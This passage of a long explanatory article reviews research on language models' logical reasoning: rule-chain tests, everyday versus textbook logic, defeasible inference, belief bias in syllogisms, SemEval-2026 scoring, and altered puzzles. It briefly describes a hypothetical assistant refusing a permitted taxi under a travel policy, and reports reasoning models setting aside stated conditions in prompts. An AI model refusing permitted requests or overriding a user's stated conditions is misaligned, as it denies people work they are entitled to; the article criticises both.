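"Every student who finished the project gets a degree" is true, so "some student finished the project and does not get a degree" is false. The program can make a problem whose answer is "unknown" by replacing the last premise with "every student gets a degree" and asking whether every student finished the project. A model that answers "yes" has committed the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

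The real problems are much longer, with chains of 5 to 20 rules. Zheng and colleagues generated 2,880 of them. The table shows the percentage that some of the models got right, and its three middle columns group the problems by their correct answer.

| Model | All | True | False | Unknown | No irrelevant rules | 20 irrelevant rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 97.8 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
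| GPT-5.4, high effort | 97.4 | 99.4 | 93.9 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 80.0 | 98.0 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 85.9 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 63.5 | 70.9 | 52.3 | 67.2 | 76.7 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 60.3 | 77.1 | 11.9 | 92.0 | 68.1 | 54.7 |

The most striking figure is GPT-5.4's 11.9% with reasoning off. The model answered "unknown" to 87.7% of the problems whose correct answer was "false". Zheng and colleagues attribute such errors partly to a habit of reasoning forwards, applying one rule after another. A model can reach a true conclusion this way, but to reject "some student finished the project and does not get a degree", it has to notice that the rules exclude every such student. If it doesn't, "unknown" looks like the cautious answer. However, the true conclusions in this test are "if" statements and the false ones are "and" statements, so the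 wording may account for some of the difference.

Irrelevant rules hurt performance more than extra length did. Adding 20 of them lengthened the problems by about 600 tokens and lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 26 points. When Zheng and colleagues added 600 tokens of unimportant filler instead, the score fell by only 1 point. The irrelevant rules share terms with the relevant ones, so the model has to identify which rules matter.

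Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at high effort were about as accurate on the longest and most complicated problems as on the simplest. The accuracy of two other reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek V3.2, fell by 9 and 13 points. DeepSeek V3.2 was also less accurate on problems about mathematics (77.9%) than on problems with the same structure about a university (96.7%), because it used mathematical facts that weren't among the premises.

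### When textbook logic and everyday judgement disagree

All of these tests take textbook logic as the standard. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (October 2026), Ozeki, Ando and colleagues looked at inferences where that standard gives odd results. They wrote 20 problems for each of ten patterns, labelled by whether textbook logic would accept the conclusion and whether everyday judgement would. The two standards disagree on six of the patterns, three of which have puzzled logicians for decades.

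**Vacuous truth.** In classical logic, "if A, then B" means "not A, or B", so it is true whenever A is false. For example, "2 + 2 does not equal 5" implies "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". Most people would reject this inference because they expect the two parts of an "if" sentence to be related.

In **Ross's paradox**, "You ought to recycle the bottle" entails "You ought to recycle the bottle or incinerate it at home" under the standard logic of obligation. This is because in every situation where you do all that you ought to, you recycle the bottle, and so you also recycle it or incinerate it. In ordinary English, however, the second sentence seems to mean that you may do either, which the first does not.

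**Free choice permission.** Someone who hears "You may have cake or fruit" naturally concludes that they may have cake. This doesn't follow in the standard logic of permission, where the sentence means only that there is at least one acceptable situation in which they have cake or fruit, and they might have only fruit in that situation.

Ozeki and colleagues tested four reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Olmo 3.1 32B Think and a Qwen3 thinking model) and three non-reasoning models (Llama 3.3 70B and the ordinary versions of Olmo and Qwen3). The non-reasoning models wrote out a chain of thought before answering. The last two columns give the average percentage of answers that matched everyday judgement.

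| Inference | Everyday judgement | Textbook logic | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | accept | accept | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Modus tollens | accept | accept | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| It is raining, so it is raining and cold | reject | reject | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| It must be raining or snowing, so it must be raining | reject | reject | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| Vacuous truth | reject | accept | 1.3 | 40.0 |
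| Ross's paradox | reject | accept | 12.5 | 50.0 |
| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | accept | reject | 36.3 | 80.0 |
| It might be raining or snowing, so it might be raining | accept | reject | 58.8 | 96.7 |
| You may take the train, so you may also not take it | accept | reject | 16.3 | 38.3 |
| It might be raining, so it might not be raining | accept | reject | 2.5 | 41.7 |

The reasoning models made no mistakes where the standards agree, and mostly gave the textbook answer where the standards differ. Ozeki and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, which is plausible because developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics, code and formal logic, where a program can check the answer (*ArgGYM*, 2026). But such training can't be the whole explanation, since the non-reasoning models also accepted Ross's paradox nearly every time when they answered without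 a chain of thought.

Ozeki and colleagues first asked the models only whether one statement "follows from" another, then added an instruction naming the standard to use. When they asked for strict formal logic, all the models except Llama gave the textbook answer to at least 92% of the problems on which the standards give different answers. Asking for an everyday, intuitive interpretation worked less well, raising gpt-oss-120b's share of everyday answers from 9% to 49% and the Qwen3 thinking model's from 28% to 76%.

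Under a third instruction, the models were asked to choose the more appropriate standard. Olmo Think then gave the everyday answer 74% of the time, and gpt-oss-20b only 20%. So it's safer to name the standard you want, though the models don't reliably apply the everyday one even when it's named.

People might not score 100% on the everyday standard either. Experts in logic assigned the labels using well-known patterns in the literature, and Ozeki and colleagues say it is still an open question how well individual problems match human judgement.

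### Whether a valid but odd conclusion is an error

A model that accepts the blue car is right by the definition of entailment. The meanings people add in everyday conversation are also easy to cancel. "You may take the train; in fact, you must" is consistent, so "You may take the train" does not entail that the listener may choose not to take it. In Ross's paradox, the duty to recycle the bottle still holds after the weaker statement is derived, and burning the bottle still violates that duty. A model that sticks to entailment is also more predictable, because its answers don't depend on guesses about what a speaker probably meant.

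However, people write prompts in ordinary English. If a travel policy says "Staff may take a train or a taxi," an employee may take a taxi. An assistant that refuses the taxi because, in textbook logic, permission for "A or B" does not entail permission for A has misunderstood the policy. Textbook logic is also not a neutral standard. Relevance logics, which require a connection between premises and conclusion, reject vacuous truth, and logicians have no agreed account of free-choice inferences like the one about the taxi.

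Stenning and van Lambalgen distinguish reasoning to an interpretation (working out what a statement means) from reasoning from one (drawing conclusions from that meaning). This distinction resolves much of the conflict. A model can first adopt the everyday reading of "a train or a taxi", which is nearly always what the policy's author meant, and then reason strictly from it.

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2025), in *RULEBREAKERS*, argue that rigid logic can be a mistake even with the most basic forms. One of their examples has these premises:

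- Anne is in either Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden.
- Anne is not in Sweden.

Elimination gives "Anne is in Stockholm", but anyone who knows that Stockholm is in Sweden will reject that conclusion. Modus tollens can go wrong in the same way. It gives "Anne is not in Sweden" from the premises "If Anne is in Sweden, then she is not in Stockholm" and "Anne is in Stockholm". Chan and colleagues cite experiments in which people typically did not draw such conclusions, though most drew the corresponding conclusions from sentences of the same form that caused no conflict.

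They built 12,800 of these problems and paired each with a version in which a change of country or category makes the conclusion acceptable. To get a pair right, a model had to reject the first conclusion and accept the second, so random guessing would score 25%. Of seven models, Llama 3 8B did best with 61%, and Gemma 2 27B got 7%. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B scored low because they accepted most of the conclusions they should have rejected, as well as all those they should have accepted. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier and answered without writing out any reasoning, so we can infer little about current models from these scores.

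The examples are a good argument against applying rules blindly, but "no" may not be the right answer to them. If a model should set zoology aside and accept from the earlier fish premises that whales have gills, it is hard to see why it shouldn't set geography aside too. The difference is that the whale premises are consistent with each other, while Anne's premises contradict each other once we add that Stockholm is in Sweden. A helpful answer would point out the contradiction, but the test allowed only yes or no. If "Stockholm" and "Sweden" were the names of two separate sales territories in a company's prompt, the answer from applying the rule rigidly would be correct.

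### Conclusions that a later premise withdraws

If birds fly and Tweety is a bird, we can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we should withdraw the conclusion. An inference like this is defeasible, meaning it is reasonable on the evidence so far but new information can defeat it. Many policies and statutes work this way, with a general rule followed by exceptions.

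Defeasible inference is therefore nonmonotonic, like the closed-world inference that Erin was quiet. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes default reasoning as drawing defeasible conclusions from incomplete information, often from general statements that tolerate exceptions. "Birds fly" is a default because a penguin doesn't make it false.

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026) tested whether models withdraw conclusions when they should. Each of its 900 generated conversations starts with some general rules and facts, then adds new information one piece at a time. After each addition, the model has to say whether the information supports a given conclusion, using only "yes", "no" or "unknown". The objects have invented names, such as Kitylu, so that a model can't rely on what it learned in training about real things such as penguins.

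Some of the problems chain defaults together (red objects are generally cubic, and cubic objects are generally heavy). In others, members of a category inherit its properties unless something blocks them. The table shows how often models that had answered "yes" were right after new information either supported or defeated the conclusion.

| Model | Defaults, supported | Defaults, defeated | Inheritance, defeated |
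|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | 97.0% | 3.5% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, reasoning on | 87.1% | 20.3% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 97.6% | 30.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 88.1% | 87.3% | 90.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 68.6% |

On default problems, GPT-5.1 almost never changed a "yes" to a "no" when it should have. Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the human tendency to accept evidence for one's beliefs and resist evidence against them. Reasoning nearly removed the difference for Qwen3-32B, but GPT-5-mini scored badly with reasoning, and Gemma 4 31B did well without a reasoning mode.

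Part of the explanation may be the difference between withdrawing a conclusion and denying it. If Kitylu turns out not to be cubic, we lose our reason to think it is heavy, but it could still be heavy. Concluding that it is not heavy would be denying the antecedent. The instructions for the inheritance problems told models to answer "no" when something blocks a property, but those for the default problems didn't explain when to choose "no" over "unknown".

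GPT-5-mini's results fit this explanation. It was nearly perfect with the clearer instructions, and it kept its first answer in only 2% of the default problems whose correct answer changed between the start and the end. Some of its errors may therefore have been answers of "unknown". GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of those problems, which looks more like a real failure to revise.

After each new fact in the default problems, the models also had to say whether it strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly answered "weaken" for 95% of the defeating facts, although it usually got the main question wrong. At first sight, the model identified the evidence against the conclusion but didn't use it to answer the main question.

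To check this, Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order of the two questions for six other models. Gemma 4 31B recognised that 97% of the defeating facts weakened the conclusion when it was asked about this second, but only 26% when it was asked first. Much of its apparent understanding had depended on answering the main question beforehand. Reversing the order did not remove the bias. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning off, the gap in accuracy between supporting and defeating facts grew from 67 to 82 points, and a Gemma model that had shown no gap now had one of 26 points.

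The program can reveal the facts in shuffled order or from general to specific, so that the latest fact is always the most specific. Sadhu and colleagues added the shuffled order to keep models from using a fact's position as a clue to its importance.

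## When a conclusion sounds true or false: the effect of prior belief

A model has expectations about the parcels, refunds and medicines in real prompts, unlike the invented objects that Sadhu and colleagues used. These expectations can change how it judges an argument, as they do in people. In 1983 the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard reported that people often accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion, and reject a valid one when they don't. Psychologists call this belief bias, and researchers who test language models usually call it the content effect.

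To measure it, a tester needs four kinds of argument. These examples come from Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
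| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

The two valid arguments have the same form, and so do the two invalid ones. Someone who judged only the form would accept the arguments about whales and robins and reject those about roses and mice. The argument about roses is tempting because all three of its sentences are true.

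The whale argument has a false premise, that all mammals walk, so some people who reject it may be judging soundness when the experimenter asked about validity. Judging soundness can't explain why people accept the argument about roses, which is neither valid nor sound.

Psychologists disagree about how belief affects people's reasoning. According to the most influential account, a fast, intuitive process competes with a slower, analytical one. Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that belief bias is a response bias, meaning that a believable conclusion makes people more willing to say "valid" whether or not the argument is. Response bias can also complicate tests of language models, because a model that generally tends to answer "invalid" can appear to show belief bias.

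### The first comparisons with people

Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022; journal version 2024) tested language models on syllogisms and on the Wason selection task, in which a person decides which cards to turn over to check an "if" rule. On both tasks, the subject matter of the problem affected the models' reasoning in ways similar to how it affects people's. Dong, Liò and colleagues, in *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), summarise the result by saying that the models did better than chance in familiar situations but often failed in unfamiliar ones.

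Eisape and colleagues compared people with language models on syllogisms in 2024. According to Dong and colleagues, the models did better than the average person but got only about 75% right, and the larger models weren't consistently better than the smaller ones. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, point out that even the largest of Google's PaLM 2 models were sensitive to the order of the terms. This is also a bias, but it comes from the structure of the argument rather than from belief in the conclusion.

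### Fourteen models from 2024 and 2025

Poddar and colleagues wrote 40 syllogisms by hand and made three more versions of each. One replaced the meaningful words with nonsense such as "blargs" and "zimons", one swapped the premises, and one did both. They gave all 160 syllogisms to 14 models, using four prompt styles and three randomness settings, and asked whether each conclusion followed.

They measured belief bias as a gap. It is the accuracy on problems where logic and belief agree (valid and believable, or invalid and unbelievable) minus the accuracy where they conflict. The average gap was 10.8 points. These are some of the results, in percent:

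| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict | Gap | Valid arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 35.2 | +46.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3 | 53.6 | +31.6 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 95.0 | 82.5 | +12.5 | 86.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 | +7.9 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 99.2 | +0.9 | 99.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2 | 98.4 | +0.8 | 99.0 |
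| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7 | 75.4 | −13.7 | 93.1 |

These scores may overstate how much more belief bias weak models have than strong ones, because the four kinds of argument were far from equally common. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, and their totals imply 18 valid believable arguments, 58 valid unbelievable ones, 20 invalid believable ones and 64 invalid unbelievable ones. A program that rejected every argument without reading it would get 64 of the 82 "agree" problems right (78%) but only 20 of the 78 "conflict" problems (26%), a gap of 52 points that doesn't come from belief.

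Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this. It accepted 16% of the valid arguments and, judging by its published precision, about 2% of the invalid ones. A model that accepted arguments at those rates regardless of belief would have a gap of about 43 points, so belief may account for only about four of the 46.9 points. Gemma 3 27B erred in the opposite direction, accepting more than half of the invalid arguments. With its acceptance rates and no belief bias, a model would have a gap of about −25 points. Gemma's actual gap was higher, at −13.7, which suggests an ordinary bias toward believable conclusions that was hidden by its high acceptance rate.

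The same calculation for all 14 models gives an average gap of about 7 of the 10.8 points without any influence of belief. The remaining difference may understate the effect of belief, because half of the problems use nonsense words, about which the models have no prior beliefs, and including them dilutes any effect in the other half. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is probably the clearest case of such an effect. Its acceptance rates predict a gap of only about 2 points, but the actual gap was 12.5.

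Poddar and colleagues also scored the models' answers about validity against a key for believability, and called the result "natural language understanding". The best models scored about 52%, near chance, which Poddar and colleagues take as a sign that the models struggle to judge plausibility. The score doesn't show this, because the models were not asked about plausibility. A perfect judge of validity would score 51%, since logic and belief agree on 82 of the 160 problems.

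### Reasoning before the answer

There is a simple way to separate belief from a habit of saying "invalid", which is to compare arguments of equal validity. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, define the content effect as

$$\text{CE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{VB}-A_{VU}) + (A_{IU}-A_{IB})\big],$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $V$ and $I$ stand for valid and invalid, and $B$ and $U$ for believable and unbelievable. A model that rejects everything scores zero on this measure. A model that says "valid" exactly when it believes the conclusion scores 1.

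They used 1,280 syllogisms about ten families of terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and ten models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Here are the accuracies of two models on the part of the data set aside for testing:

| | Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | Qwen3-14B, direct answer | Qwen3-14B, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
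| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

Without reasoning, both models rejected nearly four in ten of the valid arguments whose conclusions were false, and almost none of those whose conclusions were true. This is real belief bias. A chain of thought reduced the content effect from about 0.35 to 0.10 for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 0.21 to less than 0.02 for Qwen3-14B, which its developers trained to produce long chains of thought. (Bertolazzi and colleagues connect the effect with the similar way in which the models represent validity and plausibility internally.)

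Other results are less encouraging. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that written reasoning often kept the belief bias of the direct answer, with steps that looked logical but justified whatever was plausible. However, the models had at most 512 tokens for reasoning and answer together, which is short for a reasoning model. In an experiment by Akinfaderin and Diallo, Llama 4 Maverick showed a larger content effect when its worked examples included written-out reasoning than when they didn't. In the 14-model study, asking models to think step by step made no significant difference, but the prompt also told them to respond with exactly one word. A model that obeyed could not write out its steps unless it reasoned before starting its reply.

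So the best evidence that reasoning helps comes from models that have room to reason at length, and have often been trained to do so. This evidence doesn't justify expecting the same benefit for other biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six biases in decisions, including anchoring (the pull of a number that someone has just seen), with thinking limits of up to 8,192 tokens. None of them reliably shrank as the models reasoned for longer. However, only anchoring went in the same direction as in people, so for the other five there was no human-like bias to remove.

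### SemEval-2026 Task 11

SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language processing, devoted one of its 2026 tasks to the content effect. The organisers gave teams 960 English syllogisms for training, split almost evenly among the four kinds of argument. One invalid syllogism with a true conclusion goes roughly: not all canines are fish, no fish are mammals, so all canines are mammals.

The task had four parts:

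- judging validity in English
- judging validity in English with irrelevant premises added, and picking out the premises that the conclusion needs
- judging validity in twelve languages (English, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Portuguese, Russian, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu)
- doing both jobs in the twelve languages

The added premises make it harder to succeed by recognising a familiar three-line pattern. The other languages test whether a system's resistance to believable conclusions carries over from the English training data. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3 4B, by itself on data they built for each part. It got 84.2% right in English and 83.0% across the twelve languages, with almost the same content effect (14.7 and 14.9 points on the competition's scale). The effect rose to 17.8 when the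 multilingual data also included irrelevant premises.

The competition's content effect is the average of two components. The organisers call one of them intra-plausibility, and it compares valid with invalid arguments that are equally believable. The other, cross-plausibility, compares believable with unbelievable arguments of equal validity. With accuracies in percent,

$$C_{\text{intra}} = \tfrac12\big(|A_{VB}-A_{IB}| + |A_{VU}-A_{IU}|\big), \qquad C_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac12\big(|A_{VB}-A_{VU}| + |A_{IB}-A_{IU}|\big),$$

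$$\text{CE} = \tfrac12\,(C_{\text{intra}} + C_{\text{cross}}), \qquad \text{combined score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1+\ln(1+\text{CE})}.$$

As an invented example, suppose a system gets 98% of the valid believable arguments right, 90% of the valid unbelievable ones, 84% of the invalid believable ones and 96% of the invalid unbelievable ones. The intra-plausibility differences are 14 and 6 points, which average 10. The cross-plausibility differences are 8 and 12, which also average 10, so the content effect is 10. If the four groups are equally large, overall accuracy is 92%, and the combined score is 92 / (1 + ln 11), or about 27, compared with 100 for a perfect system.

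The organisers' web page instead describes the ranking score as accuracy divided by content effect. They can't have used that ratio, because it is undefined for a system with no content effect and doesn't match the leaderboard. In the first part, Kartáč and colleagues' system had an accuracy of 95.29% and a content effect of 3.21. The ratio of these is about 30, whereas the formula with the logarithm gives 39.1, and their official score was 39.08.

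The combined score has two weaknesses. First, it counts differences that have nothing to do with belief. A system that rejects every argument has an intra-plausibility component of 100 and a cross-plausibility component of 0, which gives it a content effect of 50. A milder form of this problem appears in the results of Akinfaderin and Diallo, who had five combinations of model and prompt vote on each training syllogism. The vote was right on 95.9% of the valid believable arguments, 96.0% of the valid unbelievable ones, 90.2% of the invalid believable ones and 91.9% of the invalid unbelievable ones. From these figures, the intra-plausibility component is about 5 points and the cross-plausibility component is less than 1. Most of the content effect this system would have under the competition's measure therefore comes from a tendency to accept too many arguments.

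The other weakness is noise. The English test had only 191 syllogisms, or about 48 of each kind, and chance alone makes some of the four accuracies higher than others. Kartáč and colleagues worked out how large a content effect to expect from a system that is equally accurate, with probability $a$, on all four kinds:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CE}] \approx 200\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{\pi N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of syllogisms of each kind. At 98% accuracy this comes to about 2.3 points, which is enough to bring the combined score down to 45. A system that makes a single mistake on the whole test scores about 58, against 100 for one that makes none. When Kartáč and colleagues compared the competition's entries with simulated unbiased systems, only four entries had a significantly larger content effect than chance would produce.

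Small differences in the ranking can mean little, as one entry shows. In *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on syllogisms with abstract placeholders in place of real things. The model reached 96.34% accuracy with a content effect of 2.15, for a score of 44.86. An unbiased system with that accuracy would on average show an effect of about 3.1 by chance. The training may well have removed the model's belief bias, but this test is too small to show whether a small bias remains.

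Kartáč and colleagues also found problems with the answer key. Of their system's 21 errors on 500 of the training problems, they blamed the system for only two. Ten came from wrong labels, and the rest from differences between Aristotle's logic and modern logic. In Aristotle's logic, "all" and "no" statements are only about things that exist, so "all roses are flowers" and "no flowers are trees" together imply that some trees are not roses. In modern logic they don't, because the premises leave open whether there are any trees. The organisers used Aristotle's logic, which a model could hardly guess from the word "valid".

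### Near-perfect scores on a small set of forms

Syllogisms have only 256 possible forms, of which 24 are valid in Aristotle's logic. Each of a syllogism's three sentences is one of four types ("all", "no", "some" or "some ... not"), which makes 64 combinations. The term that the premises share can be the subject or the predicate of each premise, which makes four arrangements of each combination.

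A system can therefore get every syllogism right by identifying its form and looking it up. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, using a table of the 24 valid forms, and got a perfect combined score. Other entries, such as *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), also used a fixed procedure to decide validity. A language model that has seen thousands of syllogisms in training could have learned something like the table. It would then reject believable but invalid conclusions in syllogisms, but might still accept them when reasoning from a contract with nine clauses.

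Dong and colleagues tested GPT-5 on all 256 forms of syllogism. It got 99.6% right with ordinary words and 100% with long strings of random symbols, a difference of one form. The test is easier than it looks, because 232 of the forms are invalid and always answering "invalid" would score 90.6%. GPT-5 still scored well above that.

A model that makes few errors also can't show a large gap in accuracy between problems where logic and belief agree and problems where they conflict. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 99.6% of its judgements right in the 14-model study, with only about eight errors in 1,920. All of its errors were on problems where logic and belief conflict, but even so the gap couldn't be much more than 0.8 points. All were also rejections of valid arguments. Belief bias would produce this pattern, but with so few errors, so would a slight excess of caution, since most of the valid arguments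 in that study had conclusions that counted as unbelievable.

For someone who uses a model, accuracy on conflicting problems matters more than the gap, and that accuracy has improved. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-32B without reasoning got less than two-thirds of the conflicting problems right, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got 99.2% right in the 14-model study. The two tests used different problems, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave the same answer to the meaningful and nonsense versions of a syllogism 99% of the time, so it can't have relied much on what it knew about the subject matter.

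GPT-5 and the best of the 14 models date from 2025, so these results don't directly measure the models that lead at the end of 2026. The newer models are unlikely to do worse on two-premise arguments, but their performance on longer problems is less certain. On the longer problems in the QMFOL test, outside knowledge of mathematics misled DeepSeek V3.2, although its predecessor, DeepSeek V3.1, had got 96% of the syllogisms right.

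## Familiar puzzles with changed conditions

The beliefs that misled models on syllogisms were about single facts, such as whether whales walk. A model may also have learned the whole solution to a well-known problem, and it can repeat that solution when the prompt poses a different problem.

Researchers test for this by taking a puzzle that appears on many websites and changing a condition so that the published answer is wrong or the puzzle becomes trivial. They check whether the model answers the version it was given. The condition that matters is explicit in these puzzles, whereas the decisive requirement in the car wash question is unstated.

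Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle starts with one pair of newborn rabbits. Each pair takes a month to mature and then produces a new pair every month, so the number of pairs runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8... *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changes the puzzle by making the first pair "permanently infertile". No rabbits are ever born, so the answer is always one pair. A model without reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model mentioned the condition but called its literal meaning "trivial", reinterpreted it as "temporarily infertile" and used the Fibonacci numbers.

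### Recalling the text or failing to reason

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) introduces trivial versions of 97 well-known puzzles, called "unpuzzles". One of the original puzzles is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour.

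The chameleons can't all become one colour, and the proof takes some thought. Each meeting lowers two of the colour counts by 1 and raises the third by 2. The starting counts leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2 when divided by 3. Lowering a count by 1 has the same effect on its remainder as raising it by 2, so the three remainders shift together and stay different from one another. If all 45 chameleons were one colour, the counts would be 45, 0 and 0, which all leave remainder 0.

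In the trivial version there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can now meet a yellow one, so all the chameleons can end up maroon.

A model that fails on this version may be recalling the old solution, or it may be unable to solve even the easy problem. To test which, Malek and colleagues moved 64 of the trivial puzzles to a new setting with the same logic. For example, the chameleons became fans of three football clubs, and when fans of two different clubs meet, they switch to the third. A model that can't do the reasoning should fail here too, but one that was misled by the familiar text should do better.

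| Model | Original, all 97 | Trivial, all 97 | Trivial, the 64 | New setting, the 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models that took the new-setting test scored 5 to 19 points higher on it than on the trivial puzzles, so the familiar text caused some of the failures. The gain for o3 is about three puzzles, which could be chance. GPT-4o still got nearly half of the new versions wrong. Those errors may show a real inability, but the new setting keeps the old puzzle's structure, from which a model could recall a solution.

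The scores for the 64 puzzles are inconsistent with those for all 97. Gemini 2.5 Pro reportedly missed 6 of the 97 original puzzles but about 18 of the 64, even though the 64 are part of the 97. The grading probably differed, since people graded the full set and a program can check the answers to the 64. Comparisons within the 64 should still hold.

The written solutions also suggest that o1 was recalling the original puzzles. Annotators found material from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions to the trivial versions. In 22 of these, o1 gave nearly the whole original solution and got the answer wrong. It correctly answered "yes" to the easy chameleon puzzle, but its reasoning was flawed. It worked through the argument about remainders, found that they no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, and concluded that one must be possible. It never mentioned that the purple and yellow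 chameleons could simply pair off.

### Sentence patterns linked to topics

One proposed cause is that models learn to associate a topic with the grammar of the sentences in which it usually appears. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained small open models from the OLMo-2 family on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as which country a place is in or what genre something belongs to, had its own sentence pattern, meaning a fixed sequence of parts of speech.

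After training, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got 94% of the facts right in their usual pattern but only 40% in a pattern from another topic. It still got 93% "right" when key words in the usual pattern were replaced with their opposites, but accuracy fell to 13% with random words of the correct parts of speech. The study's best-known example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is of this last type, so it isn't typical of the results.

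The evidence for widely used models is weaker. Shaib and colleagues counted a sentence template as familiar to GPT-4o if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar otherwise. They then replaced words with synonyms and compared the two groups. On a task about the sentiment of short messages, GPT-4o got 69% right with the familiar templates and 36% with the unfamiliar ones. Some difference was bound to appear, because a model that fails with one wording will often fail again when words are replaced with close synonyms.

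The study included no reasoning models, though Adam Zewe of MIT News reports that the researchers want to look at them next. Sentence patterns could well contribute to the errors on altered puzzles. But an altered puzzle keeps almost all of the original's words as well as its grammar, and either could lead a model to repeat the original solution.

### Conditions noted and then set aside

The puzzle about infertile rabbits is one of 80 altered puzzles, based on ten familiar ones, that Jang and colleagues used alongside 84 altered mathematics problems. They describe three ways reasoning models overrode a stated condition. Some models tried one interpretation after another and moved away from the plain one. Others decided that the prompt contained a typing or translation error. For example, one model took the sentence "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" for a mistake and solved the Tower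 of Hanoi. In other cases, the model followed only part of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent part.

Jang and colleagues tested whether the models had missed the condition or overridden it. They had another model, GPT-4o mini, compare the first 15 paragraphs of each response with the correct solution, as a rough measure of whether the model had taken the condition in. By this measure, Qwen3-32B with reasoning on took in the condition in 96% of its attempts at the puzzles, but only 38% of those attempts ended in the right answer. With reasoning off, it took in the condition in 84% of its attempts, and 74% of those ended in the right answer.

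| Model | Puzzles right, reasoning off | Puzzles right, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

Reasoning made three of these models worse and had no effect on the fourth. Other studies don't show the same harm. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 158 altered problems in Chinese, and the model got 27% right without reasoning and 25% with it. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. The reasoning model o3 scored highest with 60%, compared with 30% for GPT-4o, but o3 is also newer, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. I wouldn't blame reasoning in general from these results, since the harm appears in particular models.

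The mathematics problems in Jang and colleagues' test are less trustworthy than the puzzles. The paper prints six samples, and three of them have faulty answers:

- One asks which numbers satisfy $(x^2+2x+1)/(x^2-1) = 2$. The answer key includes −1, which makes the fraction 0/0.
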